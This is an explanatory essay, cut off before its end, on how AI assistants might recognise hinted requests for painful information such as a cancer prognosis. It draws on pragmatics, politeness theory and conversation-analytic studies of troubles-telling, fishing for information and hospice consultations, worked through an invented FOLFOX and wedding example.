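# Recognising indirect requests for hard information in conversations with AI assistants

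## What is an indirect request for hard information?

An indirect request for hard information is an attempt to learn a painful fact without literally asking for it. "Hard information" means true information that is likely to distress the person who receives it, such as a poor prognosis, rather than information that is difficult to find or understand. People make these requests of doctors and relatives, and may make them of AI assistants too. A request is a hint if the speaker could plausibly deny having asked for anything. A listener may miss a hint and leave the speaker without a fact they were looking for, or may hear a hint where there was none and tell the speaker something they did not want to know, or did not want to know yet.

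In a constructed example, a user tells an assistant that a scan shows their cancer has spread to the liver, and asks what FOLFOX is. FOLFOX is a combination of chemotherapy drugs that oncologists give mainly for bowel cancer. The message ends: "My daughter's wedding is the summer after next. Nobody has said anything about that sort of time." The user has literally asked only about a treatment.

On one reading of this wedding example, the user wants a survival estimate. They suspect that the wedding, between one and two years away, may be too far off, and they mention that nobody has said anything in order to prompt someone to tell them. But the user may only want the treatment explained. People who ask about a drug often mention what is going on in their lives, and a patient whose doctors have not talked about time may be content with that. Or the user may want the worry acknowledged, without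 any figures. They may also want more than one of these things, either together or at different times, such as sympathy tonight and a number next week. A survival figure would be a good answer on the first reading and a bad one on the other two.

Hard information differs from information that assistants withhold because it is dangerous to others, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. How sincerely the user wants those instructions makes no difference. A prognosis concerns the user's own life and the distress is the user's own, so the listener mainly has to find out whether the user wants to know. Facts about methods of self-harm are an awkward case because the danger does fall on the person asking. But that danger comes from what the person might do with the facts, whereas a prognosis hurts simply by being known.

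### How a sentence can do more than it says

The same movement can be a different act on different occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a deep bow, which could be a mark of respect, a response to indigestion or a search for a lost contact lens. A sentence can also be used to do different things, and philosophers of language have worked out a good deal about how listeners tell what a speaker is doing with it.

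The standard starting point is *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975). Grice held that talk is usually a cooperative effort, and that listeners expect each remark to suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and grouped more specific expectations under four headings: quantity (give as much information as the exchange needs), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). When a remark seems to break one of these, the listener looks for a further thought that would make it fit. For example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by conveys that too without saying it. Grice called a thought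 conveyed in this way an implicature.

The same reasoning partly explains the wedding example. The user asked about a treatment and then mentioned a wedding, which has no bearing on what the drugs are. Nothing suggests that the user has stopped making sense, and the wedding would be relevant if they were wondering whether they will be alive and well by then. The user can expect a reader to see this and has done nothing to rule it out. So the message conveys at least that the user is thinking about how much time they have, but not what they want done about it.

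Grice allowed for this kind of looseness. Sometimes several suppositions would each make sense of a remark, and the list of them may have no natural end. The speaker then conveys only that one or another of them holds. A reader who takes the survival estimate to be the only meaning of the wedding remark is reading more into it than the words support. Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature also covers both speakers who intend the listener to think something and those who are merely willing to let the listener think it. Many hints about illness may be of the second kind.

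A speaker can also cancel an implicature. The user could add "I'm not asking for a number" without contradicting anything in the message. Grice made this point about implicatures that a form of words ordinarily carries, but it also holds for a one-off remark like this one. By contrast, a person who has asked "How long have I got?" can withdraw the question but cannot truthfully deny having asked it.

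John Searle's *Indirect Speech Acts* shifts the focus from the thoughts that speakers convey, Grice's subject, to the actions they perform. Searle observed that a speaker can mean exactly what a sentence says and also do something else by saying it. Someone who says "I want you to do it" states a wish, but is mainly making a request. *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* applies Searle's terms to an insulting question. Someone who asks "do you not have any other dress outside this one?" uses a secondary act, the question, to perform the primary act, asserting that the other person always wears the same dress.

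Many indirect requests are so familiar that nobody notices they are indirect. "Can you tell me how long people usually live with this?" is literally a question about the listener's abilities, but everyone hears it as a request for the figure. It is hardly a hint, because the speaker could not credibly deny having asked. *Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978) draws this distinction between indirect requests and hints as part of a general theory of politeness, based on a detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. A person speaks "on record" when the intention is clear. *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a University of Southampton summary for students, describes going "off record" as speaking ambiguously enough that nobody can hold the speaker to a particular intent. It also lists the option of not raising the matter at all, as when a patient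 never mentions the wedding.

### Why people hint

People sometimes hint for social reasons. In Brown and Levinson's theory, people try to protect "face", both their own and each other's. Face includes a wish for approval and a wish to be free to act, and a request threatens the second. *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* (Pinker, 2007) describes this threat as growing with the size of the favour, the social distance between the two people and the listener's power. A hint reduces the threat because the listener can ignore it without refusing a request. For example, if a guest remarks that the soup is bland, the host can either pass the salt or let the remark go by.

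A request for a prognosis puts pressure on the listener in a way that a request for salt does not. Pinker points out that merely asking some questions can trap the listener, because one answer would do damage, another would be a lie, and declining to answer would reveal the truth. A doctor who believes that the patient will not live to see the wedding is in this position if the patient asks outright. If the patient only mentions the wedding, the doctor can stay silent about the prognosis without that amounting to an answer.

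Hinting also protects the speaker from refusal. Heritage's *Conversation Analysis* reproduces an exchange in which John, who is about to invite Judy over, first asks what she is doing, and she tells him that she is going out. Because he checked first, he doesn't have to make an invitation that she would have to turn down. A patient can use a hint to test whether a doctor, or an assistant, is willing to talk about time at all.

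According to the literature reviews that Pinker cites, people judge hints to be much less polite than openly deferential requests, perhaps because a hint can make the speaker seem devious and leaves the listener to work out what is wanted. This counts against the part of Brown and Levinson's theory that ranks off-record speech as the most polite strategy, suited to the gravest impositions. Pinker explains hints by their deniability, and his explanation applies even when the two parties' interests conflict. For example, a driver stopped by the police does not know whether the officer is honest. If he offers no bribe, he gets a ticket either way. If he offers one openly, a dishonest officer lets him go, but an honest one arrests him. If he wonders aloud whether they might "take care of it here", a dishonest officer still lets him go, but an honest one only writes the ticket because he could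 not prove anything.

The comparison with a patient is loose, since a doctor is not an adversary and nobody punishes a patient for asking. But in both cases the speaker is uncertain about the other person, and asking plainly changes the situation permanently. Pinker argues that after a direct request each party knows that the other knows, so neither can go on as if the subject had not come up, whereas after a hint they still can. The drawback is that a hint vague enough to deny may also be missed. *Disentangling Politeness Theory and the Strategic Speaker approach* (2014), a review of both accounts, adds immediacy and intimacy to the social motives for speaking off record.

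The other kind of motive is private and would remain even if there were no risk of offence or refusal. A person may want to control how much they learn, and when. A direct question about survival invites a complete answer, and the person can't unlearn a survival figure once they have heard it. A hint lets them find out what sort of answer is coming and stop there. Pinker discusses this wish as rational ignorance, the choice not to know something that bears on one's own interests because the knowledge would have effects one could not control. His examples include people who avoid reviews that reveal a film's ending, and children of parents with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, who usually refuse the genetic test. He adds that most of us would rather not know the day on which we will die.

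Pinker offers these examples as illustrations, without figures, and does not use them to explain hinting. He connects veiled speech with strategic ignorance, where people are better off not receiving a threat or not knowing a secret that others would extort from them. The idea that patients hint to control how much bad news they hear is therefore an inference from his examples. It is plausible, and it matters for AI assistants in particular because a user who felt no need to spare software embarrassment could still have this reason to hint.

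### What recorded talk can show

Theories of implicature and politeness explain how a hint is possible, but not which reading of it is right on a given occasion. The philosophers Grice and Searle also worked mostly with invented examples. Conversation analysis, which studies recorded and transcribed talk to find how people carry out actions turn by turn, developed partly in opposition to that practice. Harvey Sacks began it in lectures at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1964. As Heritage recounts, Sacks objected that research on imagined sentences is limited to what an audience will find reasonable, whereas close study of recordings turns up things that nobody would have thought to invent. The wedding example is also invented, so it can illustrate a problem but is not evidence of how patients talk.

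Analysts in this tradition start from the fact that listeners face the problem too and must solve it on the spot. If A tells B that someone has just vandalised A's car, B must decide whether this is a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for being late, and B's reply will unavoidably reveal the decision. The reply is therefore the first evidence of the remark's function. In one recording that Heritage discusses, a health visitor watches a baby chewing on something and remarks that he is enjoying it. The father treats this as small talk and simply agrees, but the mother treats it as possible criticism and says that the baby is not hungry, because he has just had his bottle.

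The second piece of evidence is what the first speaker does next. Marty asks Loes whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. Marty then asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall. Loes says, "Oh, you want one," and Marty confirms it. She had taken his first question as a request to look at a calendar, and realised from his second that he wanted one to take away. In what Heritage calls the three-step model, one speaker makes a remark, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first speaker then lets that understanding stand or corrects it. Until the third turn, neither party can know that they have understood each other.

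Hints can leave a similar trace. Schegloff's *Confirming Allusions* describes a practice in which a speaker agrees with the other person by repeating what that person has just said. The repeat confirms both the content and that the speaker had already been conveying it indirectly. Suppose the assistant in the wedding example wrote that the user might be wondering whether they will be there, and the user replied, "Whether I'll be there." If the practice carries over from speech to typing, that reply would be stronger evidence of a hint than a plain "yes", which a person might give to a thought that had only just occurred to them. A reply that they had only wanted to know about the side effects would be evidence against a hint. Analysts have also found fishing in recordings, where people get someone to volunteer information by reporting how little they themselves know. The sentence "Nobody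 has said anything" has that form.

None of this shows what a person inwardly wanted. The founders of the field held that private states of mind could not explain how people understand one another, so they studied only what speakers make public. Even the term "preference", which sounds psychological, refers in Heritage's account to the accepted ways of handling things like offers and refusals, whatever the people involved want. The health visitor went on to mention the brand of formula the baby was getting, but we cannot tell from a transcript whether she had meant to criticise.

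The gap is widest with hints, because people hint so that they can let the request drop. If a user gets an explanation of FOLFOX and types "thanks, that helps", the transcript is the same whether they were hoping for a survival estimate or wanted only the explanation. An assistant also has to answer the wedding message before the user's next message can show how they meant it. If it answers with a survival figure, the user can object but will already have read it.

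## How do people seek information without asking for it?

Pomerantz (1980), in *Telling My Side*, described how fishing works. The speaker has seen or heard part of an event from the outside and is talking to someone who took part in it and knows the rest. The speaker reports the outside view without asking a question. The other person does not have to answer, but the report gives them an obvious opening to volunteer the missing part.

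*Fishing for information* (Turowetz, 2023) reproduces one of Pomerantz's examples. A woman, G, asks another, S, whether S has just seen her. S says no, and adds that she was trying to call G all day and the "line wz busy for like hours" (the spelling follows the pronunciation). S knows only that she couldn't get through, while G presumably knows who was on the phone and why it took so long. S doesn't ask, but Turowetz notes that G can hear the report as an attempt to find out.

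G doesn't explain. She says a long "oh", then another, breathes in, says "well", and tells S she is coming over in a little while to help S's brother. S says "good", and G adds that she knows he needs some help. Perhaps G did not notice that S was curious, or noticed and preferred not to say. Or she may have thought that S mainly wanted to get hold of her, in which case a promise to come over was a good answer. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right, but in each case G did not have to refuse anything.

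Fishing succeeded in another call that Pomerantz analysed, which is reprinted in Heritage's *Epistemic Status* (2026). Emma rings Nancy, who asks how she is. Emma says she is fine and, without a pause, that Nancy's line has been busy. Nancy says yes and explains that her father's wife called. She adds that she always talks for a long time when this woman calls, because the woman can afford the call and Nancy can't. Emma answers with a loud, drawn-out "oh". Nancy could have stopped at "yes", but Emma already knew the line had been busy, so a bare confirmation would have told her nothing new. Nancy's longer answer is evidence that she took the remark as a request for the reason.

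The two reports are nearly the same, and each woman added hers to the answer to a question, so neither the wording nor the position obviously explains why Nancy gave a reason and G did not.

Turowetz takes three features of these tellings from Pomerantz. The speaker describes how they learned what they know, as S did by mentioning her attempts to ring. The speaker also treats the other person as having better access to the matter, and leaves them to search for an event that would explain the experience, such as a long call from a relative.

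According to *Telling My Side*, people fish for information when asking for it directly would bring disapproval. Asking "Who were you talking to all that time?", for example, might sound like prying. Turowetz reports that Pomerantz also suggested that people generally treat offers as preferable to requests, and that a person who responds to fishing appears to be offering. Fishing fails unless the other person works out what the speaker wants and is willing to supply it.

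An indirect request does not always mean that the subject is delicate. In *Direct off-record requests?*, Ogiermann (2015) studied Polish families at home and found that some of the hints people used to get someone to hand them an object were simply a shorter way of asking. A user who types a clipped remark to an assistant may likewise be saving effort.

Palliative care researchers use "fishing" differently. In *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk*, a "fishing question" is an open-ended question that a doctor asks directly about a patient's thoughts or concerns.

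### Who knows more, and who may say so

Fishing depends on both people recognising that one of them knows more. The linguist William Labov and the social work scholar David Fanshel had described a related effect in 1977. If A says something about a matter that B knows and A doesn't, B will hear a question even though the sentence is a statement. Heritage's example is "You know where he is then". Epistemic status is his term for a person's standing on a matter relative to the other people present. It varies from topic to topic. Our own memories, hopes and fears are ours to know about, members of a profession share a body of knowledge, and two people who escaped an earthquake together share knowledge of that experience.

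Heritage (2013), in *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds*, argues that a speaker's epistemic status, meaning how much they know relative to the listener, can override grammar in determining whether an utterance is a question. He says statements used as questions are the most common way of questioning in English and many other languages. If people type as they talk, an assistant that responded only to question marks would miss many requests. But it shouldn't look for a hidden request behind every sentence, because Heritage also describes the form of a sentence as a fairly reliable guide to what the speaker is doing with it. For example, someone who asks "What is this drug?" usually wants to know what the drug is.

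Epistemic status includes rights as well as access. A neighbour may have heard about someone's diagnosis and still have no right to announce it. People can also resent being told things they regard as theirs to know. *Narratives about epistemic trespassing* (2024) drew on sixty recordings of conversation made at a university and found close friends telling stories about people who had disregarded the teller's expertise in an area tied to their identity. The tellers vilified the offender and explained why they themselves were the real authority. An assistant that tells a user they are frightened of dying before a wedding risks a similar offence, because the user is the authority on that fear. This risk is an inference, since the offenders in those stories were people.

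Not all conversation analysts accept that epistemic status explains so much. In *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions*, Lindwall, Lymer and Ivarsson (2016) discuss an invented example in which someone on the telephone says "It's raining". If she has just woken up indoors and her friend is in the park, the friend may hear a question, but if she is the one in the park, it will sound like news. Heritage's supporters explain the difference by which of them knows about the weather. Lindwall and colleagues reply that the example just puts the same words into two different scenes, and that the theory does not tell us which details of a scene matter. It does not explain, for example, why it should count that she has just woken up but not that she watched the forecast.

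Lindwall and colleagues also argue that most of the ambiguity comes from taking sentences out of conversation. What people said just before usually makes the point of a remark clear, and many of the ambiguities theorists can think up don't confuse the people talking. Some of the uncertainty in the wedding example may be of this kind, since nobody said anything before it. But a first message to an assistant often has nothing before it either. The assistant then has only the message and what it can reasonably assume about who knows what, so it has to rely on the kind of reasoning that Lindwall and colleagues consider overrated between people.

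### Asking for an explanation off the record

S and Emma were fishing for the reason the other person had done something, which conversation analysts call an account. Chase Raymond and Tanya Stivers wrote a 2016 chapter on indirect requests for accounts, which they called "off-record account solicitations". The chapter appeared in Robinson's (2016) edited volume *Accountability in Social Interaction*, which distinguishes two senses of being accountable. A person may be morally responsible for what they did, or may only need to make it understandable to others. "Your line's been busy" could be a mild complaint or plain curiosity, and Nancy's story about the long call would answer either.

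People have a reason to explain themselves even when nobody asks. Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi (2024), in *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, examined recordings of everyday interaction for moments when someone departed from what the conversation called for, for instance by not answering a question. Others were more likely to reproach the person if they gave no explanation. They tended to let a first offence pass or object only weakly, and they objected more strongly when the person persisted.

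People who fish for information give up some of this protection. Someone whose direct question goes unanswered can say "I asked you a question", one of the reproaches that Stivers and colleagues mention. S could not have said that to G. A user who had only hinted at a question about survival could not say it either, if the assistant explained the drugs and stopped. The user would have to ask outright or drop the matter.

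### A test the patient did not ask for

Patients hint to get things done as well as to find things out. *Accomplishing a request without making one* (Gill, Halkowski and Roberts, 2001) analyses a single primary care visit in which a patient delicately hinted that an HIV test was warranted. Her physician recognised the implicit request and responded to it. A patient who hints in this way gives reasons for a test and leaves the doctor to propose it.

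Gill and colleagues studied one visit closely because they thought earlier research had treated requests and responses as simple categories to tick off. *A Taxonomy of Requests by Patients (TORP)* shows that this kind of counting can produce useful results. Its coders found 772 requests among 139 patients, 619 for information and 153 for the physician to do something. They agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 40 cases, and patients with more unfulfilled requests were less satisfied with their visits. But coders who agree on the requests they notice can still all miss the same hints. TORP's coders also listened to visits live or on tape because the system's developers believed that some requests were hard to identify without the speaker's intonation, which typed messages lack.

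One visit can't show how often patients hint or how often doctors notice, but it does show that a hint can work when the listener has no inside knowledge of the speaker's life. G knew about her own telephone line, whereas the physician knew about HIV and could order a test. An assistant's position is closer to the physician's, though it usually can't order anything. The case is also only a partial guide to hard information, because patients can't decline a survival estimate after hearing it, as they can a proposed test.

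### How far fishing fits an assistant

Strictly speaking, users cannot fish for an assistant's inside knowledge of events in their own lives, because the assistant was not there. If a user writes that the consultant went quiet when the scan came up, the assistant can list reasons why doctors go quiet, but it cannot identify which one applies. It does have a great deal of general knowledge that the user may not have, such as what a drug does or how long groups of patients with a similar diagnosis have lived. This resembles a profession's shared knowledge in Heritage's scheme. To fish for this knowledge, the user has to believe that the assistant has it, so someone who thinks of the assistant as a dictionary of drug names is unlikely to be fishing for a prognosis.

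The parts of the wedding message differ in who knows more about each.

| Part of the message | Who knows more | Does it have the form of fishing? |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer has spread to the liver | The user | No. The user is informing the assistant. |
| What is FOLFOX? | The assistant | No. This is an open question. |
| The wedding is the summer after next | The user | No, though it supplies the length of time that matters. |
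| Nobody has said anything about that sort of time | The user knows what people said, the clinicians know why, and the assistant knows general survival figures | Partly. |

The last sentence reports limited knowledge, as S's report did, and shows roughly why it is limited. The user has listened to their clinicians and heard nothing about time. But S was talking to the person whose line had been busy, whereas the assistant had no part in the clinicians' silence. The user may want to know why nobody has mentioned time, which only the clinicians can really explain. If they want to know what the clinicians would have said, the assistant can supply part of it by giving figures for other people, though these leave out whatever the clinicians know about this patient.

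The sentence could also be a complaint about the clinicians, or the user could be reassuring themselves that the doctors would have spoken up if there were anything to worry about. In the second case, replying with a survival figure would be cruel. So the fishing form makes it more likely that the user wants to know something, but it doesn't show how much they want to know.

Suppose a user pastes in a scan report and writes, "She went through this so fast. I only caught the first line." The user has again said how they learned what they know and where their knowledge stops, but this time the assistant has the missing part, which makes the case much closer to Emma's call. The user could still deny having asked for every finding, and might want only the second line explained, or want to be told that it is normal not to take it all in. The assistant also has only the text of the report, so it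 can explain what a phrase means but not what the radiologist privately suspected.

The other difficulty is that an assistant rarely leaves a remark unanswered, whereas a person can usually ignore someone who is fishing for information. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied recordings of people with robots and voice agents and found that they spoke with the constant risk in mind that anything they said might trigger an uninvited response. Typing removes part of that risk, because the user decides when to press send, but the assistant will then answer whatever the message contains, and at length. The University of Georgia's *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation*, an article on a study of ChatGPT conversations, contrasts people, who interrupt and adjust as they go, with systems that generate a complete response before the exchange continues. Emma could have interrupted Nancy's story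 at any point, but an assistant may have finished a paragraph on survival before the user has read its first line.

An assistant that explains only the drugs does much the same as G, who changed the subject to S's brother. But G at least said two long "oh"s first, so S could tell that G had taken in what she said.

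## When does talking about a trouble ask for information or advice?

A user who tells an assistant about a bad scan may want something done about it, or may just want to tell someone. Conversation analysts call the second activity troubles-telling, in which a person recounts a difficulty and the listener's first task is to attend to that person. In a service encounter, one party brings a problem and looks to the other to solve it. People may use the same words in both. If a tenant tells the landlord that the boiler has broken down, the landlord should hear a request for a repair. A colleague who hears the same sentence over lunch can't fix the boiler and will probably offer sympathy, or perhaps the name of a plumber.

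Gail Jefferson, who developed conversation analysis with Sacks and Schegloff, spent years studying recordings of people talking about their troubles. Her paper *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation* (1988) sets out a typical order for these tellings. They start with the first sign that something is wrong, which may come in the answer to a routine "How are you?", then move to the announcement and telling of the trouble, and end with a gradual shift to other subjects. She called this only a "candidate" sequence because some conversations followed it well and others only in a distorted form. It may be that long stretches of talk never have more than a rough order, or that the order is strict but circumstances disrupt it.

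In speech, the listener can respond at each stage, and the response affects whether the next stage comes. A typed message can combine the stages. In the wedding message, the user announces that the cancer has spread, asks about a drug and mentions what is at stake before the assistant has responded.

### Glosses, and what opens them

People often leave out part of a painful or awkward matter when they summarise it. *On the interactional unpackaging of a 'gloss'* (Jefferson, 1985) calls such a summary a gloss. It may be general, incomplete or slightly misleading, but it sounds adequate when the speaker says it. Only later talk shows that there was more, and whether that talk happens depends partly on the listener.

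A listener can press a speaker for details that a gloss, or loose summary, leaves out. In one call, a husband rings his wife to see whether she has gone to work. She describes her morning down to a muffin and a spoonful of cereal, then says that she got a bad stomach ache, so she lay down, and the next thing she knew it was eleven o'clock. When he later asks whether she was on the couch or in the bedroom, she says she was in the bedroom, sleeping. Jefferson points out that "I lay down" suggests someone who still means to go to work, whereas this woman had gone back to bed.

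Sometimes the speaker wants to tell the rest of a story but needs an opening. In a long call, Lottie tells her sister Emma that she and a friend swam in the nude until about two in the morning. Emma starts laughing as Lottie gets to the late hour, well after the mention of nudity, and then talks about the moonlight, the stars and the wind. Lottie drops the subject but keeps coming back to it. Almost forty minutes later, Emma replies that she used to do the same in the Colorado River and has always liked it. Lottie immediately says "Me too" and tells a more intimate part of the story that she had left out.

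In another, much more painful case of Jefferson's, a boy called Thomas was alone at home and phoned his mother's friends to ask where she was. One of them, Vera, later asked the mother, Jessie, "Where did you get to last night?" Jessie defended herself with details of times, roads and a stop to buy butter. She said she had come home to find Thomas in tears and did not know why.

Jessie told another friend, Ida, something different. Ida had fished for the story by mentioning only that Thomas had rung. She said she had asked him whether he was all right, and had thought he might have done something and be frightened to say. Before Ida had finished, Jessie said she had seen that Thomas had been crying, though he denied it. The only explanation she could think of was that two police cars had stopped outside and he thought she had had an accident. The boy's father had died about eighteen months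 earlier.

Ida had already shown concern when she reported what she said to Thomas, but Jessie told her the rest only after hearing what Ida had thought. Jefferson suggests that people are reluctant to say that their first thought was a catastrophic explanation. Witnesses to shootings, for example, often report that they first took the noise for a backfire. Once Ida had offered a harmless explanation, Jessie could reply with the terrible one. Jefferson also suggests that people may commonly say "I don't know why", as Jessie did to Vera, in place of a thought that is too awful to mention.

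There are other ways to read these two calls. Jessie may have trusted Ida more, or had longer to think, since Vera was asking about the night before and Ida had to ask which day it had been. If Jefferson is right, though, a listener's response can determine whether someone voices a fear at all. "That sort of time" in the wedding message could be a gloss for "before I die", and the user might say so to a reader who responded to the remark but not to one who ignored it. The comparison is imperfect, because Jessie was holding back an explanation she already had, whereas the user would be holding back a question.

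### Advice that arrives during the telling

A listener who tries to help can also cut short a person's account of their trouble. Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, argued that tellers resist advice because it changes the two people's roles. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of “Just [do X]”*, summarise the argument that accepting advice would make the teller an advice recipient and the listener an advice giver, and would move attention from the teller's experience to a problem in need of a solution. On this account, even good advice may fail if it comes while the person is still describing the trouble. Advice also implies that the giver knows more about the matter, which a person describing their own trouble may not want to concede.

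Holmes and colleagues follow one such case through a telephone call between two friends. Katharine tells Jenny her score on the law school admission test, which Jenny works out is a little more than half. Katharine says that's very bad, and repeats it when Jenny questions this. Jenny asks whether Dave has his score yet, but he isn't taking the test until December. She then asks whether Katharine will take it again. Katharine says no, and when Jenny asks why not, she says she doesn't really want to. A moment later she says with a laugh, "I've stopped crying."

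Jenny asks Katharine whether she was crying. Katharine says, "Oh I was hysterical," and Jenny says nothing. Katharine says Jenny knows how much she put into this, and Jenny again says nothing. Katharine says she feels better now, that the next question is what to do next year, and that she doesn't think she will go to law school, at least not right now. Jenny asks whether she is serious, and Katharine says she is. Jenny asks, "Why don't you try taking it again?" Katharine says she doesn't know if she could put herself through it all over again. Jenny tells her to "just study differently this time".

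Katharine gave Jenny several chances to respond to her feelings. Jenny asked questions or said nothing, and kept coming back to retaking the test. Holmes and colleagues argue that the word "just" then made things worse. It presents the solution as easy, which makes the trouble look small and implies that Katharine could not manage something simple.

But timing alone may not have been to blame. Katharine had already said that she wouldn't retake the test, so Jenny's advice would have been poor at any point. Katharine had also brought up next year herself, which a friend might reasonably have taken as an invitation to make suggestions.

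The advice is more apt in one part of Emma and Lottie's call, where Emma says her toenails are falling off and Lottie describes an ointment that healed her friend Isabel's nails. Emma shows interest by repeating the ointment's name and asking whether Isabel's nails were as bad as hers. But when she starts to describe her own two big toenails, Lottie reads aloud from the label, including the part about eczema and athlete's foot. Emma seems to have wanted both the name of the ointment and some attention to her toenails, and she got only the first. An assistant that replies to a frightening symptom with a thorough account of treatments may be making the same mistake as Lottie, even if everything it writes is correct and useful.

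Jefferson and Lee's argument only partly applies to a survival estimate, which isn't advice because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Giving a figure for people with similar cancers would move the conversation from the person to the disease, much as Jenny's questions moved it from Katharine to the test, but it wouldn't imply that the user had overlooked an easy solution.

### When the listener's job is to do both

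Helpline counsellors often have to hear callers out and help them solve problems in the same call. Feo (2012), in *Asymmetry in interaction on a men’s relationship counselling helpline*, analysed 169 calls to MensLine Australia, which offered men both a chance to talk about their relationships and practical ways of coping. The service assumed that men prefer practical solutions, but most of the evidence for this came from surveys and interviews, in which men may partly be presenting themselves as they think men should be.

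The recordings suggested something different. When a caller said he was ringing for advice, the counsellor accepted this as a sufficient reason for the call. When a caller described his trouble instead, the counsellor would try to steer the call towards solutions, and callers routinely resisted. Feo concludes that most of the men appeared to have rung to talk to someone. This is an inference from how they behaved in the calls, but that behaviour is a better guide to what they wanted from the calls than a survey answer about help in general.

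The opposite mismatch occurred on Child Health Line, another Australian service, where parents often rang for medical advice that the nurses were told to avoid giving. According to research that Feo reviews, the nurses explained the limits of their expertise, left decisions to the parents or treated a medical question as one about child development. Sympathy alone would hardly have satisfied a parent who wanted to know whether a fever was dangerous.

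Feo also describes a compromise from Kids Help Line, where counsellors were supposed to avoid telling young callers what to do. They phrased suggestions as questions about what the caller could manage. One counsellor asked whether there was any way the caller could replace something with an eyeliner they could afford. This leaves the caller to judge whether the idea would work. But phrasing advice as a question does not by itself make it welcome, since Holmes and colleagues think Jenny may have been doing the same thing when she first asked whether Katharine was going to retake the test.

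These cases suggest features an assistant could look for in a message. They are rules of thumb, and one message may have several.

| Feature | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The person says that they want advice. | A request for advice |
| The person asks something that the listener can answer. | A request for information |
| The listener is responsible for the trouble or able to fix it. | A request for practical help |
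| The person tells a story about what happened and how it felt, without saying what they want. | Troubles-telling |
| The person turns down a suggestion and goes back to their own experience. | Troubles-telling that has not finished |
| The person returns to a matter that got little response before. | Something still untold |
| The person raises the question of what to do next. | A request for advice, but only weakly, as Katharine's call shows |

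The table doesn't establish why the user in the wedding example mentioned the wedding and the doctors' silence. If the user brought up the wedding again after the assistant explained the drugs, it would be much more likely that the user had left something unsaid. Even then, it might be a fear they wanted to talk about rather than a request for a figure.

### Has someone who opens a chatbot already asked for a service?

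Katharine, Jessie and the two sisters were talking to friends or family. Someone who opens a chatbot has gone to a tool that answers questions, so they are arguably in a service encounter before they type anything. If so, an assistant that replies to a question with sympathy has misunderstood what the user came for. This argument has some merit, because Katharine could expect Jenny to care that she had been crying, while a user may not expect that from software.

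But people can contact a service without wanting it to solve anything. Many MensLine callers resisted solutions, even though its counsellors worked to a solution-focused model. MensLine did invite callers to talk, with the words "talk it over" in its logo, and people may have other expectations of a product sold as an assistant.

The objection is harder to make about a doctor's reception desk, because people go there to get something done. *‘I don't know how to explain this’*, a study of patients and receptionists in GP surgeries, found that patients also told their troubles there while pursuing practical goals. The receptionists paid some attention to patients' feelings, but the pressure to finish the task quickly often mattered more.

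An assistant should therefore answer the question about FOLFOX. Making the user discuss their feelings first would be tiresome and rather presumptuous. The user's choice to come to an assistant is much weaker evidence about whether they want a survival figure. The listeners in all these recordings were people, so the recordings can show how premature advice affects the way someone tells their trouble, but not how often assistants give such advice.

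## How do seriously ill patients raise the question of how long they have?

The recordings closest to the wedding example come from consultations between people with incurable illnesses and their doctors. In *How and when do patients request life-expectancy estimates?*, Pino and Parry (2018) analysed ten consultations in which three specialists at a UK hospice talked with patients about how long they might live. Most of the patients showed an interest in an estimate without asking for one, and left the doctor to work out that this was a request.

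One patient spoke of "waiting for the Grim Reaper, but I don't know when he's coming". Another worried about not lasting as long as people had thought. Pino and Parry also recorded a patient saying "No one's ever talked or said anything about the actual cancer", then mentioning how quickly it grows. This remark closely resembles the last sentence of the wedding message, and a real patient used it to seek an estimate. As with fishing, the patient mentions a gap in their knowledge to someone who could fill it, and the doctors in these recordings treated such statements as requests.

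*Talking about dying*, Research Outreach's article about the study for general readers, describes when the patients raised the subject. In seven of the ten consultations, the patient raised it with a statement, straight after the doctor had given them a chance to steer the conversation. Some doctors had asked whether there was anything the patient would like to ask. Others had asked whether the patient worried about what was coming, or mentioned that they could talk about the future at a later appointment. The other three patients asked outright, in words like "How long have I got?", after the conversation had turned to scan results, prognosis or where the patient would die.

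The researchers' explanation is that someone who asks "Can you do this?" treats the request as reasonable and probably easy to grant, whereas someone who says "I wonder if you could" accepts that it may be neither. A statement therefore puts less pressure on a doctor who may be unable or unwilling to give an estimate.

A simpler explanation for the three direct questions is that somebody had already brought up the subject, so there was less to be careful about. Or those three patients may just have been blunter, and ten cases are too few to tell.

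A user's first message to an assistant resembles the seven cases in that the user is also free to choose the subject. But a doctor who asks whether a patient worries about what is coming has shown some willingness to hear the answer, and an empty text box gives the user no such sign. If patients make cautious statements partly to test the doctor, users may have at least as much reason to test an assistant.

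### What patients say along with the request

The patients often added information that would help the doctor decide what to say. According to Research Outreach, they mentioned what they already knew. One recalled asking at the start and being told it was about a year. They also described how they felt about it, and one said they did not mind because they knew they were dying. Patients said they were ready to hear more, sometimes with a reason. One told the doctor not to be squeamish and mentioned having a few things to do. They also acknowledged that the doctor couldn't be exact.

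All of this affects what an estimate would mean to the patient. "About a year" would hardly surprise someone who heard the same figure in the spring, but it could devastate someone who was expecting ten years. When patients left this information out, the doctors asked for it before giving an estimate, and sometimes suggested waiting until another appointment.

The hospice recordings mostly show requests that begin indirectly and become clear within a few turns, as when a patient says "I wanna know." The wedding message ends before the request becomes clear. The user says what they know about the disease, reports that nobody has talked about how much time is left, and mentions a date that would give them a reason to ask. They don't say how they feel about the answer or whether they are ready for it, which a doctor would most need to know before giving a figure.

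The researchers also chose these ten consultations because life expectancy came up in them. The collection might therefore leave out patients who made a similar remark but got no response, or who made one without wanting an estimate. The study is good evidence that a cautious statement can be a request for a prognosis, but it can't show how often such statements are requests.

### Where in the talk the remark comes

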